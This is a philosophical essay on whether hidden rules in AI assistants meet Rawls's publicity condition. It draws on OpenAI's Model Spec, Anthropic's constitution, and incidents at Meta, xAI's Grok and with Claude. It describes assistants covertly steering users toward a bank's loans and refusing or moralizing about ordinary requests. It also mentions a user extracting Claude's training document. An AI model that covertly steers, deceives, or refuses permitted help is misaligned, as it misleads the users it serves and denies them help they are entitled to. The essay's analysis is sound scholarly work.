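Eggleston admits that such cases are bizarre, but they are enough to refute a requirement meant to hold in every possible world. They count less against a requirement limited to actual conditions, which he grants might be useful. He also allows that a moral claim can count against a theory if it belongs to a rival theory, or at least to a sketch of one. Rawls's condition meets that standard because it belongs to a worked-out account of how free and equal people can live under shared institutions, though a utilitarian may reject that account.

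### Kogelmann on open government

Brian Kogelmann makes a different case against publicity in *Secret Government* (2021). He argues that the drawbacks of transparency are as weighty as the best arguments for it. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on the book, describes his most striking proposal, that legislators should vote by secret ballot. Citizens would learn which bills passed and by how many votes, but not how each legislator voted.

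Secret ballots already protect against vote buying, because the buyer can't check how a person voted. Kogelmann applies the same reasoning to lobbyists. A donor who can't see whether a legislator supported his amendment has less reason to pay for that support, so secrecy should reduce the political influence of money. The evidence that campaign contributions change how legislators vote is mixed. One research review that Kogelmann cites found little sign of an effect, while another found that there is one. Studies of the work legislators do in committee, before the final vote, find a stronger effect.

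Kogelmann also wants much of the debate to take place in private. The US Federal Reserve's committee on interest rates meets in private, but in 1993 it began to publish transcripts of its meetings five years after they took place. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that its voting members then became less likely to voice dissent, and that members changed their minds less often during meetings. This is good evidence that an audience, even a distant one, makes experts more guarded, but it doesn't show that the committee's decisions got worse.

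Private debate also has drawbacks. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, delegates from slave states could refuse to join the union unless it allowed slavery, a threat that would have been harder to make in public. To address this, Kogelmann proposes having members explain and criticize the decision publicly afterward, and electing legislatures by proportional representation so that members represent more interests.

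These proposals hide how legislators make a law but leave the law itself public. Someone could accept all of them and still hold that people must know the rules they live under. They are also compatible with much of full publicity, since a published explanation can give citizens the justification for a law without revealing who said what.

### Strict requirements and matters of degree

The autonomy argument gives the best support for a strict publicity requirement. A person can't endorse a rule that she doesn't know exists, however much she benefits from it. Freeman makes the underlying point that principles that aren't public can't serve as principles of justification among free and equal persons. Anyone who believes that authority is legitimate only if the people under it can endorse its terms should therefore reject secret rules that bring only ordinary gains in welfare. Piper's argument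 about manipulation also supports a strict requirement, because bypassing an adult's judgment wrongs him even when it works out well. The catastrophes Eggleston describes are a reason to allow rare exceptions. A utilitarian, or anyone else who treats autonomy as one good among many, will not be convinced that the requirement is strict.

The other considerations have to be weighed. A society can have more or less civic friendship, which depends on shared knowledge, and might reasonably give up a little of it for a large benefit elsewhere. The argument from stability depends on a prediction about how people will react, and it favors secrecy where secrecy would better protect a just institution. How precise a rule must be, and how easily outsiders must be able to check it, depends on the burdens it imposes. Kogelmann's evidence bears on how openly people should make the rules, which also depends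 on costs and benefits.

The strict requirement therefore depends on a claim about authority. It is most convincing for a state, which people can't easily leave and which can force them to obey.

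## Whether the condition applies to a company's AI system

Rawls meant the publicity condition for the basic structure of society, which is the way a constitution, the law of property, the economy and the family fit together to assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Outside that structure, he left people largely free to pursue their own aims. A restaurant, for example, doesn't have to publish how it assigns tables. Like a restaurant, a company that runs an AI assistant can't tax or imprison anyone, and a person who dislikes the assistant can close the app.

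Anyone applying the condition to a private product therefore has to either show that the product belongs to the basic structure or find another argument for publicity. Iason Gabriel takes the first approach, while Seth Lazar and Reuben Binns offer arguments that don't depend on the basic structure.

### AI inside the basic structure

Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that society's basic structure consists of people and technology working together. Algorithms now help decide who gets bail, welfare, public housing, a mortgage or insurance. They can also change the outcomes they predict. If a lender's system labels a borrower a risk, the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

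Rawls had two grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice, and Gabriel thinks both apply to these systems. The first is background justice. Many separate transactions, each fair, can leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer, so a just society needs institutions that prevent or correct this. Systems that allocate credit and benefits now affect how well those institutions work. The second ground is that a practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances, as losing a food subsidy does.

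Gabriel concludes that where both grounds hold, an organization can't justify its system by appealing to its private goals. It has to offer a public rationale, test the system before using it, and explain its performance in terms that people without technical training can debate.

Gabriel is more cautious about search engines and recommendation systems, which resemble a general assistant more closely. They probably affect people profoundly, because they influence what people believe and want, but he isn't sure that they matter to background justice. He has two fallback arguments. First, Rawls didn't count the media as part of the basic structure, yet thought justice still restricted how a society could organize them. Second, the political theorist Langdon Winner held that citizens should have a say over any technology with a great enough impact. In later work, which *Measuring AI Accountability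 Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) summarizes, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling also call for principles that come from fair processes. These arguments support consulting the public about AI, but they fall well short of requiring common knowledge of an assistant's rules.

Morten Bay, who writes on the ethics of technology, complains that researchers often lift Rawls's ideas out of the theory that gives them their meaning. Rawls called his principle about the worst off "a macro, not a micro principle". Bay mainly criticizes a proposal to have an AI agent write a social contract for human beings. He rejects it because, for Rawls, the people who will live under a social contract have to work out its terms themselves. He accepts Gabriel's argument, which applies publicity to major institutions, but his criticism counts against asking what people behind the veil of ignorance would think of a single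 reply to Ana. The condition applies, if at all, to the institution that produces the reply.

Bay also suggests when a private company might count as such an institution. He includes Google, because people rely on its search engine and phone software much as they rely on a public utility, but not Microsoft, despite its enormous market shares. One can dispute where he draws the line, but if he is right, a company needs more than many users to qualify.

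### Power that people can check

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defines power in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022) as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when those people can't do the same in return. He argues that for power to be legitimate, the powerful must use it for good ends, stay within limits, follow known rules, and have the right to hold it, which he traces to authorization by the people subject to it. His publicity requirement is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the powerful meet these standards.

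One reason is practical, since people can't enforce limits if they can't tell when someone has crossed them. Lazar also argues from equality. He thinks that if you can't tell whether the powerful are treating you as an equal, you don't have an equal relationship with them, even if they happen to treat you well.

In his third argument, Lazar compares authorization to consent, which has little force when a person doesn't know what she is consenting to. He imagines a town that has a computer secretly pick a thousand residents as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The town did appoint him, but he can't prove it, and Lazar doubts that his order gives you any reason to obey.

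This requirement demands less than Rawls's condition, because people need only be able to find out how power works. Lazar also holds that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the individual affected, so an account of the whole system is often enough. Where openness would let people game the system, the public's representatives can receive the account privately. In Dev's case, the company could therefore meet the requirement by fully explaining the rule for vulnerable users to a legislative committee, even if Dev knew nothing about it.

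### What an accountable company would have to explain

Binns, who studies computing and its regulation, considers an applicant who demands a justification after a bank's automated system rejects her loan application. The bank might cite its method's past success, the science behind its credit test or even divine providence, and she might accept none of these. If the bank's standards decide whether a justification is adequate, accountability becomes a formality, but if the applicant's standards decide, she can veto even an accurate and fair system. Binns's solution is public reason, which requires the bank to defend its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept.

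Those standards cover evidence as well as morality. Even if women drive more responsibly than men on average, reasonable people can disagree about whether that correlation alone justifies charging men more for insurance. The standards also rule out some complaints. A tenant whom landlords used to favor because of his religion has no grievance when a new scoring system stops favoring him.

Public reason doesn't by itself require anyone to publish a rule, so Binns argues for disclosure on the grounds of accountability. The bank can't answer the applicant without telling her something about how its system works. But she knows the bank has turned her down, whereas Ben and Dev have no reason to ask because they don't know that anything has happened to them.

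A company could avoid this problem by explaining its system before anyone complains. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) describes what the company would need to disclose, using the example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The public would learn the system's goals, such as security, fairness and little disruption for fans, and how engineers turned those goals into numbers, perhaps by treating admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan and defining fairness as equal error rates across races and genders. The vendor would publish the test results and describe the data behind them. The public would also get proof that the stadium applies the same system to everyone.

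Loi and colleagues call these four parts value, translation, performance and consistency transparency. They want the disclosures to give critics something definite to dispute, and don't expect them to persuade everyone. A security expert, for example, would surely object to treating those two errors as equally bad.

Companies more often try to explain single decisions, typically by naming a change that would have altered the result. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had earned $5,000 more. This helps her if she wants to reapply, but it doesn't justify counting income in the first place. It also can't reveal patterns across many decisions. A lender could disadvantage a racial group by relying on ZIP codes, and no individual explanation would mention race. An explanation might also suggest bias by showing that an applicant's race affected the outcome,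 even though the engineers had included race to make the system's errors more equal across racial groups.

If the assistant told Dev that it would have been less cautious at noon, he still wouldn't know how often such guesses are wrong.

No model predicts human behavior perfectly, but design publicity also gives people a reason to accept some mistakes. Loi and colleagues, borrowing from Rawls's account of just institutions, argue that even a mistaken decision is justified if it results from the consistent use of a justified system. A hospital that allots scarce treatment by lottery, for example, can't abandon the lottery when the head physician's son needs a place. Repeatedly retraining a model makes consistency harder to achieve, so in high-stakes uses developers should at least announce and justify each change.

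Publishing more can do harm. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* begins by favoring full transparency but ends by restricting much of it to oversight bodies, because open datasets would expose private information, open models would help people game them, and companies insist on their property rights. These are good reasons to withhold data and code, but weaker reasons to withhold a system's goals, its definition of fairness and its error rates, which are much of what design publicity would disclose.

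### Voluntary use and the freedom to switch

A company can reply that nobody has to use its assistant. Someone who dislikes its rules can try a competitor or ask a friend, and by staying she accepts the terms.

This reply works badly for hidden rules. Ben can't decide to leave over an instruction he has never heard of, so his freedom to switch protects him only if somebody tells him about it. The reply also doesn't cover people who never chose the system, such as job applicants whose prospective employer uses it to screen them.

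Lazar adds that one person's consent can harm others, since the data she shares may let a company draw conclusions about people who shared nothing. Consent also has moral force only when there is a reasonable alternative. He argues that if the alternative exists only because a competitor governs its service conscientiously, the careless company is free-riding on the competitor's efforts. This last step seems too strong, because competition often creates alternatives this way. If the only alternative to a bad bakery is a good one, the bad bakery's customers still buy their bread voluntarily. The argument is stronger when leaving is hard, for instance when an assistant holds years of someone's records.

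Gabriel's argument is the least vulnerable to this objection because people can't opt out of the basic structure. A woman who distrusts the software at her benefits agency can't take her claim to another agency. Binns's applicant can try another lender, but that won't help if all the lenders use the same score. Lazar's argument weakens as leaving becomes easier, and it has little force for a service that people can replace in a minute.

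### Influence without coercion

Answering a question isn't coercion, either. Ana can ignore everything the assistant tells her about loans.

*Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* (Boettcher 2016) argues that the subject of public justification is not coercion but political decision-making about the basic institutional structure, although the coerciveness of that structure is part of why justification is necessary. This gives little help to someone who wants to extend public justification to a chatbot, because the chatbot would still have to be part of that structure.

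In a later lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar counts ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the systems that now connect people and reshape their relationships. Such systems can govern by nudging people or removing options, without threatening anyone.

In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), a commentary on the lecture, the philosopher Renée Jørgensen agrees that this is governance but denies that it is new, because law has always worked partly by omission. Until 1974, for example, American women couldn't hold credit cards in their own names. No one had to threaten them, because they weren't eligible. She would begin with the rights of the people subject to power and ask what justifies each limit on their options, whoever imposes it.

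A criminal law may have to be public to work, since people can't obey a prohibition they don't know about, but a rule that removes an option works just as well on people who have never heard of it. Jørgensen therefore calls publicity an accidental virtue of governing by prohibition, and warns against relying on it in either law or software.

The objection still has some force. Dev's assistant discourages him from borrowing, but he can take out the loan anyway, whereas a bank's scoring system can deny it to him. If the assistant steers millions of people the same way, its developer has a good deal of influence over society, but less power over any one person than a bank that can refuse them credit.

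Gaus extended public justification beyond coercion in a different way. When one person tells another that he must not lie, she claims moral authority over him even without threatening him. Gaus held that such a demand has authority only if the other person has sufficient reason to accept the rule behind it. Chad Van Schoelandt goes further in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*. He argues that justifying rules to each person helps make a certain kind of moral community possible, rather than making coercion permissible. To limit interference, he relies on particular rights and norms instead of Gaus's general principle that coercion needs public justification.

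Suppose the assistant refuses to help Ana compare car loans and tells her that borrowing for a car is irresponsible. It has made a moral demand of her, or passed on the company's, and on Gaus's view the demand needs a justification she has reason to accept. An assistant that only adds up the interest makes no such demand. Neither does the one that quietly steers Dev, because making a demand of someone requires letting him know about it. The extension to moral demands therefore covers assistants that moralize better than it covers those that steer users secretly.

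### Companies and states

One objection to applying the condition to companies is that even a powerful company doesn't claim to rule on the public's behalf. Lazar answers by distinguishing three kinds of authorization. A government acts in the public's name. A company sometimes acts on the public's behalf, as when the law makes online platforms police copyright, and then it should meet nearly the same standards as a government. Most companies act only by the public's leave, so society lets them operate but they don't represent anyone. They must still be able to show that they have permission, but the standards for how a government uses its power may not apply to them. The developer of an ordinary assistant seems to belong in this third group, so Lazar's distinction gives it considerable freedom.

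In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) gives less weight to companies' private status, arguing that developers who write "constitutions" and guardrails for widely used models are performing a public function without public authorization. Meta has set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Such a board may make a company apply its rules more fairly, but it can't justify the company having so much power. Where explaining each decision isn't feasible, Abiri would accept substitutes such as stable published principles for the whole system. OpenAI's Model Spec is something like this.

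Abiri, though, uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful. His argument gives companies and regulators a reason to expect resistance to rules that people can't see. It doesn't establish that hidden rules are wrong, since people might trust a company that hides a lot from them.

### Benefits claims, general assistants and recipes

A system that decides benefits claims should meet the condition in full, even if a contractor builds the software. It belongs to the basic structure on both of Gabriel's grounds, it acts in the public's name, and claimants can't go elsewhere. The rules, the evidence behind them and their justification should be public, with narrow exceptions for details that would help people commit fraud.

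In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people it identified as having been overpaid benefits, and its errors fell hardest on those who could least afford them. A class action then revealed that the system relied on a way of averaging income that, as Lazar puts it, it had no business applying. Someone might prefer an accurate system that nobody can explain to a worse one that everybody understands, as many patients would with a medical treatment. That preference is easier to justify in medicine, because clinical trials can test a treatment and doctors usually want what their patients want. Benefits claimants often can't count on comparable tests or on the agency wanting what they want.

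A general assistant with very many users is a harder case. It may shape what people believe on a large scale, but it is doubtful that it belongs to the basic structure, it usually acts only with the public's permission, and most people can still use something else, so the condition applies to it only weakly. Its developer should publish the assistant's aims and general rules, disclose that it treats people differently and on what kinds of grounds, and release enough information about its performance for competent outsiders to judge it. Not every user has to know these things or know that other users know them. The duty would be stronger if people came to need one particular assistant to find work or deal with the government.

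Whether the condition applies depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself. If Ben's bank used the same model to decide who gets a loan, the system would be allocating credit, and Gabriel's argument would apply to it directly. The system now only recommends loans, so the case for full publicity is weaker, though the money at stake makes it stronger than it is for casual conversation.

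The condition doesn't apply to a recipe assistant. Its developer may have secretly told it to prefer butter to olive oil, but nobody's life chances depend on that instruction, and a cook who dislikes the results can use a cookbook instead. The developer still has ordinary duties of honesty and safety, so it must not present a sponsor's sauce as an impartial choice, and it must make sure the assistant gives accurate information about nut allergies.

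## Rules hidden from the people they affect

Ben doesn't know what his bank told the assistant, or even that it told the assistant anything. Companies can hide rules from customers in several ways, which leave customers in quite different positions.

If an assistant tells a customer that it has instructions about loans but can't share them, the company has hidden only the rule's content, and the customer can discount the advice or ask someone else. If the assistant won't acknowledge any instructions, the company has also hidden the rule's existence, and the customer has no particular reason to be careful. A company can also hide the limits on what such rules may contain. The customer may then know that businesses give assistants confidential instructions, but she can't tell whether the worst case is a cheerful tone or a recommendation that costs her thousands of dollars.

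A developer could publish strict limits on operators' rules and let operators hide any rules that stay within them, an approach called higher-order disclosure. Ben would then know that no bank could make the assistant lie about the cost of a loan, even if he never found out whether his own bank had given it instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both practice a version of this approach.

### What operators may keep confidential

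In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to keep the full text of operators' instructions private by default. It compares the assistant to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't show it to customers or, unless company policy allows it, admit that it exists. The assistant may usually tell people what it can do and which family of models it belongs to, but it should avoid confirming or denying that it has confidential instructions.

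In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant that it can't grant refunds and that it should use sympathetic language when it turns people down. The shop lets the assistant share the rule about refunds but not the one about language. The assistant refuses to show customers its full instructions, but it gives a straight answer if they ask whether it can grant refunds. This division is sensible because the refund rule affects what the customer should do next, and the advice on tone hardly does.

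OpenAI also tells the assistant not to apply an instruction quietly if doing so would mislead the user. If an operator requires metric units and someone asks how many miles away the sun is, the assistant should mention that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometers. But OpenAI makes an exception for instructions "explicitly marked as confidential", and the bank marked its instruction confidential, so the rule doesn't protect users in cases like Ben's. The 2025 edition even permits an untruthful answer as a last resort, for example when refusing would reveal something an operator has designated as secret.

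OpenAI's notice of the October 2026 revision, which Releasebot reproduces, does not mention confidentiality.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lets operators tell Claude to withhold its system prompt and the name of the model behind a product, but Claude must not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against users' basic interests. Claude must also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes a related passage that lets Claude keep its reasons for declining to itself but requires it to be a "transparent conscientious objector". It must not give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is the best it can do.

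OpenAI and Anthropic rank honesty and confidentiality differently. OpenAI protects privileged information with a root-level rule, which operators and users can't switch off. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists truthfulness among the defaults that an explicit instruction can override. Anthropic generally ranks ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness to operators and users. Keeping an operator's secret is a form of helpfulness, so honesty should take priority when keeping the secret would require a lie.

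These promises don't cover every model in the same way. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it, so someone who deals with one of those models can't assume that the published limits hold. OpenAI applies the Spec to the models in its own products and those it offers to developers, but it makes some commitments only for its own products. For example, it promises people who use ChatGPT access to the important rules behind the model's behavior and the reasons for them. It encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it, partly because users "can always access a transparent experience" in OpenAI's own products. That option is of little use to people who don't realize that the product they are using is less transparent.

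Rules can also be hidden from operators. OpenAI may add its own messages to steer a model inside another company's product, and it warns that the developer may not know what those messages contain or that they exist. The bank that imposes a hidden rule on Ben could therefore be subject to a rule it doesn't know about.

### Whether publishing the limits is enough

The closest parallel is a government agency that refuses to confirm or deny that a document exists, under a general principle that the public can debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle allows this only if the agency has a legitimate ground for denying access and saying more would jeopardize the goal it is protecting.

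Sidgwick, by contrast, wanted to keep even the doctrine that permits secrecy fairly secret. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". A citizen who is refused by an agency knows that agencies sometimes refuse in this way, and she can campaign for narrower grounds for refusal. In Sidgwick's society she wouldn't know about the doctrine, so she couldn't campaign to change it.

An assistant that follows a published rule to neither confirm nor deny its instructions is much closer to the agency than to Sidgwick. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the citizen knows she didn't get the document she asked for, whereas Ben asked about a loan and got what looked like a complete answer. The citizen can also ask a court to review the refusal. OpenAI can take action against an operator that deceives people in ways its usage policies forbid, but Ben is unlikely to complain about an instruction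 he doesn't suspect.

The published limits also have to be specific enough to be informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary legal system whose goal is peace, though people accept its rulings more readily because they think the goal is justice. The judges can't announce this policy without defeating it, but they could announce a more general one, that whenever a legitimate goal is best served by letting people think you are pursuing a different legitimate goal, you should let them think so. Publishing the general policy wouldn't reveal the secret, because nobody could tell from it that the courts were an example.

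A developer could do the same thing by announcing that operators may customize the assistant for legitimate business purposes. Ben could read the announcement without suspecting anything about his loan.

Kant's test can't settle how specific a rule must be, but for hidden instructions one can start from the purpose of disclosure. Published limits are specific enough if a user can work out the worst that a hidden instruction could do to her in the decision she is making, and if an outsider who sees the instruction can judge whether it is within the limits. The sentence about legitimate business purposes meets neither condition. A better rule would be that an operator may promote its own products, but the assistant must say when it is leaving out competitors and must never misstate a price. Ben would then know what to expect, and no bank would have to reveal its actual instructions.

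Some existing limits are this specific. If an operator told Claude to insist that it was human, anyone who saw the instruction would know that it broke Anthropic's rules. The ban on turning Claude against users' basic interests is harder to apply. If the bank's loan costs Ben $900 more than a competitor's, two careful readers could disagree about whether the bank has violated the ban. OpenAI has a similar difficulty. In one of its examples, an operator has the assistant answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. It generally allows this but warns that "some forms of intentional deception" break its usage policies. A user can't tell from that phrase which forms are acceptable.

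Some safety rules need not be published in as much detail. OpenAI points out that a detailed policy on dangerous information may contain the information it is meant to protect. A company can reasonably announce that its assistant refuses certain kinds of help with weapons without publishing the exact boundary. A user who crosses that boundary will usually see a refusal, so she at least knows that a rule has affected her.

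Users also need to know whose limits apply. If a bank withholds the name of the model behind its app, Ben can't tell which developer's document to look up. The bank should either name the developer or state the limits itself.

Publishing precise limits on hidden instructions doesn't make the instructions public in Rawls's sense. If his condition applies to the bank's particular instruction, higher-order disclosure fails because Ben still doesn't know the rule. It is more likely to satisfy the condition if the published limits count as the governing principles and the instructions count as internal rules, which Rawls allowed people to keep to themselves if the rules served accepted ends and didn't harm outsiders. Good limits would hold operators to both requirements. But the limits would also have to be common knowledge among users, and posting a long document online doesn't achieve that.

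The publicity condition applies only weakly to a general assistant, so higher-order disclosure may be all that people can demand for most of its instructions. It isn't enough for a system that decides benefits claims, because a claimant would take no comfort in hearing only that the rule used to decide her case was of a permitted kind.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

A company might answer that users have little claim to see its instructions because the instructions aren't addressed to them. This answer gets some support from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), which distinguishes conduct rules, which set out how the public should behave, from decision rules, which set out how officials should respond to what people have done.

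Dan-Cohen imagines that the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so that each group can hear a different message about the law. Suppose that a man commits a crime because someone threatens him. The public hears that threats are no excuse, which encourages people to resist them. Judges hear that they should excuse him, because it may be unfair to punish him for giving in to pressure that most people couldn't have withstood. If the public overheard the message to the judges, some people might give in too easily. Real citizens and officials aren't fully separated, but Dan-Cohen thinks that partial separation sometimes occurs, for instance because ordinary people don't follow the law's technical language.

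A specification or system prompt looks like a set of decision rules, because it governs how the assistant responds and doesn't require Ben to do anything. People need to know a conduct rule to obey it, but Ben can't disobey the bank's instruction, whether or not he knows about it. One common reason for publishing rules therefore doesn't apply to him.

This gives users a weaker claim to know some rules. Ben has no strong claim to know which database the assistant searches first or how it formats a table. But the argument does not weaken his claim to know about the instruction to favor the bank's loans. The hidden rule treats the threatened man better than the public message led him to expect. Hardly anyone would defend the reverse, in which officials announced a light sentence and secretly told judges to impose a heavy one. Ben's situation is closer to the reverse, since he expects help with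 his question and gets a sales pitch.

The timing also differs. A judge applies a decision rule after the defendant has acted, but the assistant applies the bank's instruction while Ben is still deciding, and he may sign a loan agreement because of it. The bank addressed its instruction to the software but meant it to influence what Ben does.

Dev's rule is a harder case, because the company may sincerely regard it as lenient. Yet the extra caution could leave him without a car he needs for work. The company can't find out whether he would see this treatment as kind if it keeps the rule from him.

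The developers don't rely much on the argument about who the rules address. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, but OpenAI says the document's primary audience is human. It argues that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does, so they can question treatment they think is unfair. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude and published it anyway. If these are good reasons to disclose a developer's rules, they also apply to an operator's rules, at least when those rules change the substance of an answer.

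### Four cases of hidden rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Among other things, it permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, but the children who used the chatbots and their parents couldn't see it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. The rule clearly failed Kant's test. It also failed Luban's stricter version, because the public's anger had a sound moral basis.

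Meta said that the passage was an error and that its policies prohibited content that sexualizes children. If so, the company had a suitable limit but also an internal rule that violated it, and publishing only the limit would have falsely reassured parents. The value of higher-order disclosure therefore depends on how well hidden rules are checked against the limits, which is a task for audits.

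On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. The company said that somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and that the change had bypassed its review process and violated its internal policies. Users couldn't see the instruction or the policies that set limits on it, and the instruction came to light because it worked so clumsily. It would also do badly on Kant's test, because political steering works less well on people who know about it.

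In response, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and let people comment on them. That goes further than higher-order disclosure, since outsiders can read the instructions themselves. Publishing the prompts would probably expose even a change too subtle for anyone to notice in Grok's replies, if the published text matched the one in use.

But publishing the system prompt can leave more fundamental rules hidden, as happened with Claude. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss obtained a long document about Claude's values from the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 that wasn't part of its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and on 21 January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution for anyone to reuse. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes), over ten times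 the length of the system prompt already published for the same model. Someone who had read only that prompt would have missed most of what Anthropic had written to shape Claude's behavior.

This document passed Kant's test, since the company could acknowledge and then publish it without defeating its purpose. Before publication, it failed any standard that requires people to actually know the rules. Users were talking to a model trained on a text that they couldn't read and mostly didn't know about. The secrecy may not have harmed them, but they couldn't judge whether it had.

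Anthropic disclosed a different kind of rule when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, explained that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the exact triggers secret, because people who want to misuse the stronger model could otherwise avoid them. The policy therefore passes Kant's test, and it is a reasonable use of higher-order disclosure if the announced categories are clear enough for users to know which kinds of work it might affect.

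A user also needs to know when the safeguards send her question to a weaker model. A biologist who asks an innocent question and is told about the switch can rephrase her question or check the answer more carefully. Without that notice, she may take a worse answer for the best one available, which is the kind of deception that the constitution forbids Claude to practice. The constitution governs the model's behavior, and another part of the product may decide to switch models, but a company that takes its own standard seriously should apply it to the whole product.

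Meta's rule came out through a leak, Grok's through a malfunction and Claude's through a curious user. Only the routing rule became public because the company chose to announce it. A company can always believe that its hidden rules would withstand public scrutiny, and Meta's staff may well have believed it. Disclosure lets other people check whether that belief is right.

### What the bank should tell Ben

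Under the 2025 edition of the Model Spec, Ben's bank could probably keep its instruction confidential, as long as it avoided any deception that OpenAI's usage policies forbid. If Ben asked whether the bank had told the assistant to favor its loans, the assistant could decline to answer. Claude could also decline, but it couldn't deny that the bank had told it to. It also couldn't tell him that the bank's loan was the cheapest if it knew of a cheaper one.

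Ben could learn a good deal from a refusal, but only if he thought to ask. Both companies' rules therefore protect a suspicious customer better than a trusting one. A customer who assumes the assistant is comparing all the available loans won't ask the question that would make him doubt it.

The bank could fix this without publishing its whole system prompt by putting a sentence above the chat saying that the assistant recommends the bank's own loans and doesn't compare them with other lenders'. It could keep the exact wording of its instructions, its advice on tone and its methods for spotting fraud private. Higher-order disclosure is enough for those, because the bank has legitimate reasons for secrecy and Ben loses little by not knowing them.

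Promoting the bank's loans isn't a good enough reason to hide the instruction from Ben. An agency's silence about a document can protect something important, such as an intelligence source. But if the bank told Ben about its instruction, it could still advertise its loans, and he could still choose one. The bank would lose only the extra business from customers who mistake a sales recommendation for impartial advice.

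## Rules tailored to each person

The bank's hidden instruction at least applies to all its customers, whereas Ana, Chloe and Dev ask the same assistant much the same question and get three different kinds of advice. The developer could say that it has three rules for them, or one rule that takes account of facts about each person. If the second description is acceptable, a company could publish one rule, treat every person differently, and still claim to satisfy the publicity condition.

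### One rule or many

The second description amounts to a rule schema, one general rule that takes facts about the person and the context as inputs and yields the behavior each person gets. In symbols,

*b* = *F*(*i*, *o*, *c*),

where *i* is the person, *o* the operator, *c* the context and *b* what the assistant does. Chloe's inputs include her request about interest, and Dev's include the hour at which he writes. The function *F* is the same for both.

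But any list of private rules fits this form. Suppose a company writes a separate secret rule for every user, and let *rᵢ* be the rule for person *i*. The company can then define *F*(*i*, *o*, *c*) = *rᵢ*(*o*, *c*), which means "treat person *i* by rule *i*". This single rule covers everyone, and the company could publish it without revealing Dev's rule. In *Law is Impersonal*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott makes a similar point about legislation. If everyone had their own law, he writes, a community would have no general norms left, except perhaps one "giving force to the particular commands of the machine".

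A company that can't use Dev's name in a rule can still single him out by his traits. Rawls required principles of justice to be general, which ruled out both proper names and "rigged definite descriptions", phrases designed to pick out a particular person. Ten yes-or-no traits allow 1,024 variants of a rule, and 33 allow more variants than there are people on Earth. A table with an entry for each combination could therefore give almost anyone a private rule without naming anybody. Training a model on enough personal data might produce something like this table even if nobody meant to rig it.

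A simple rule can produce a large number of variants. Suppose an assistant gives a person one point for each of 20 traits and becomes more cautious as the score rises. People could learn this rule in a minute, although it covers all 1,048,576 combinations of traits. If the company filled in a separate entry for each combination, with no pattern, it could publish the whole table and people would still not understand how the assistant treats them.

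### The debate about personalized law

Legal scholars have argued about a version of this problem. In their 2021 book *Personalized Law*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat proposed using data about individuals to give different people different legal rules. As Ben-Shahar (2022) explains in *What Is Personalized Law?*, dangerous drivers might have to drive more slowly, and people who are poor or prone to mistakes might get longer to cancel a contract. The minimum age for buying alcohol could depend on a person's safety score. To the objection that this would treat people unequally, he replies that ignoring relevant differences between people is unjust. He argues that because the law would weigh many facts about each person, it would treat everyone as "a pool of one" instead of lumping people together by race or sex.

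Endicott thinks the book treats two different proposals as one. In one example, David gets a parking fine of $97, while a friend with a lower income pays $39. Endicott likes this idea if a city can make it work, but he points out that it is an ordinary general rule, with a basic fine that the city multiplies by about 2.5 for people with high incomes. Income tax also gives people different bills under the same law. He objects to a system that would study each person's spending, estimate what they could afford and send them a bill, because nobody could give a reason for the amount except that the machine had produced it.

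In *The Death of Law?*, Endicott and Karen Yeung (2021) imagine a "legal satnav", a phone app that tells each person what the law requires of her at every moment. She would know her own legal position far better than most people do now, but they argue that the app would replace law with management, because the rule of law needs clear, open and stable general rules that legislatures promulgate and officials can defend with reasons. A driver with such an app might know that her speed limit today is 43 miles an hour without knowing why, or what the limit is for the car behind her. Similarly, an assistant that told each user how it would treat her would still leave her without the reasons for that treatment or any knowledge of how it treats others.

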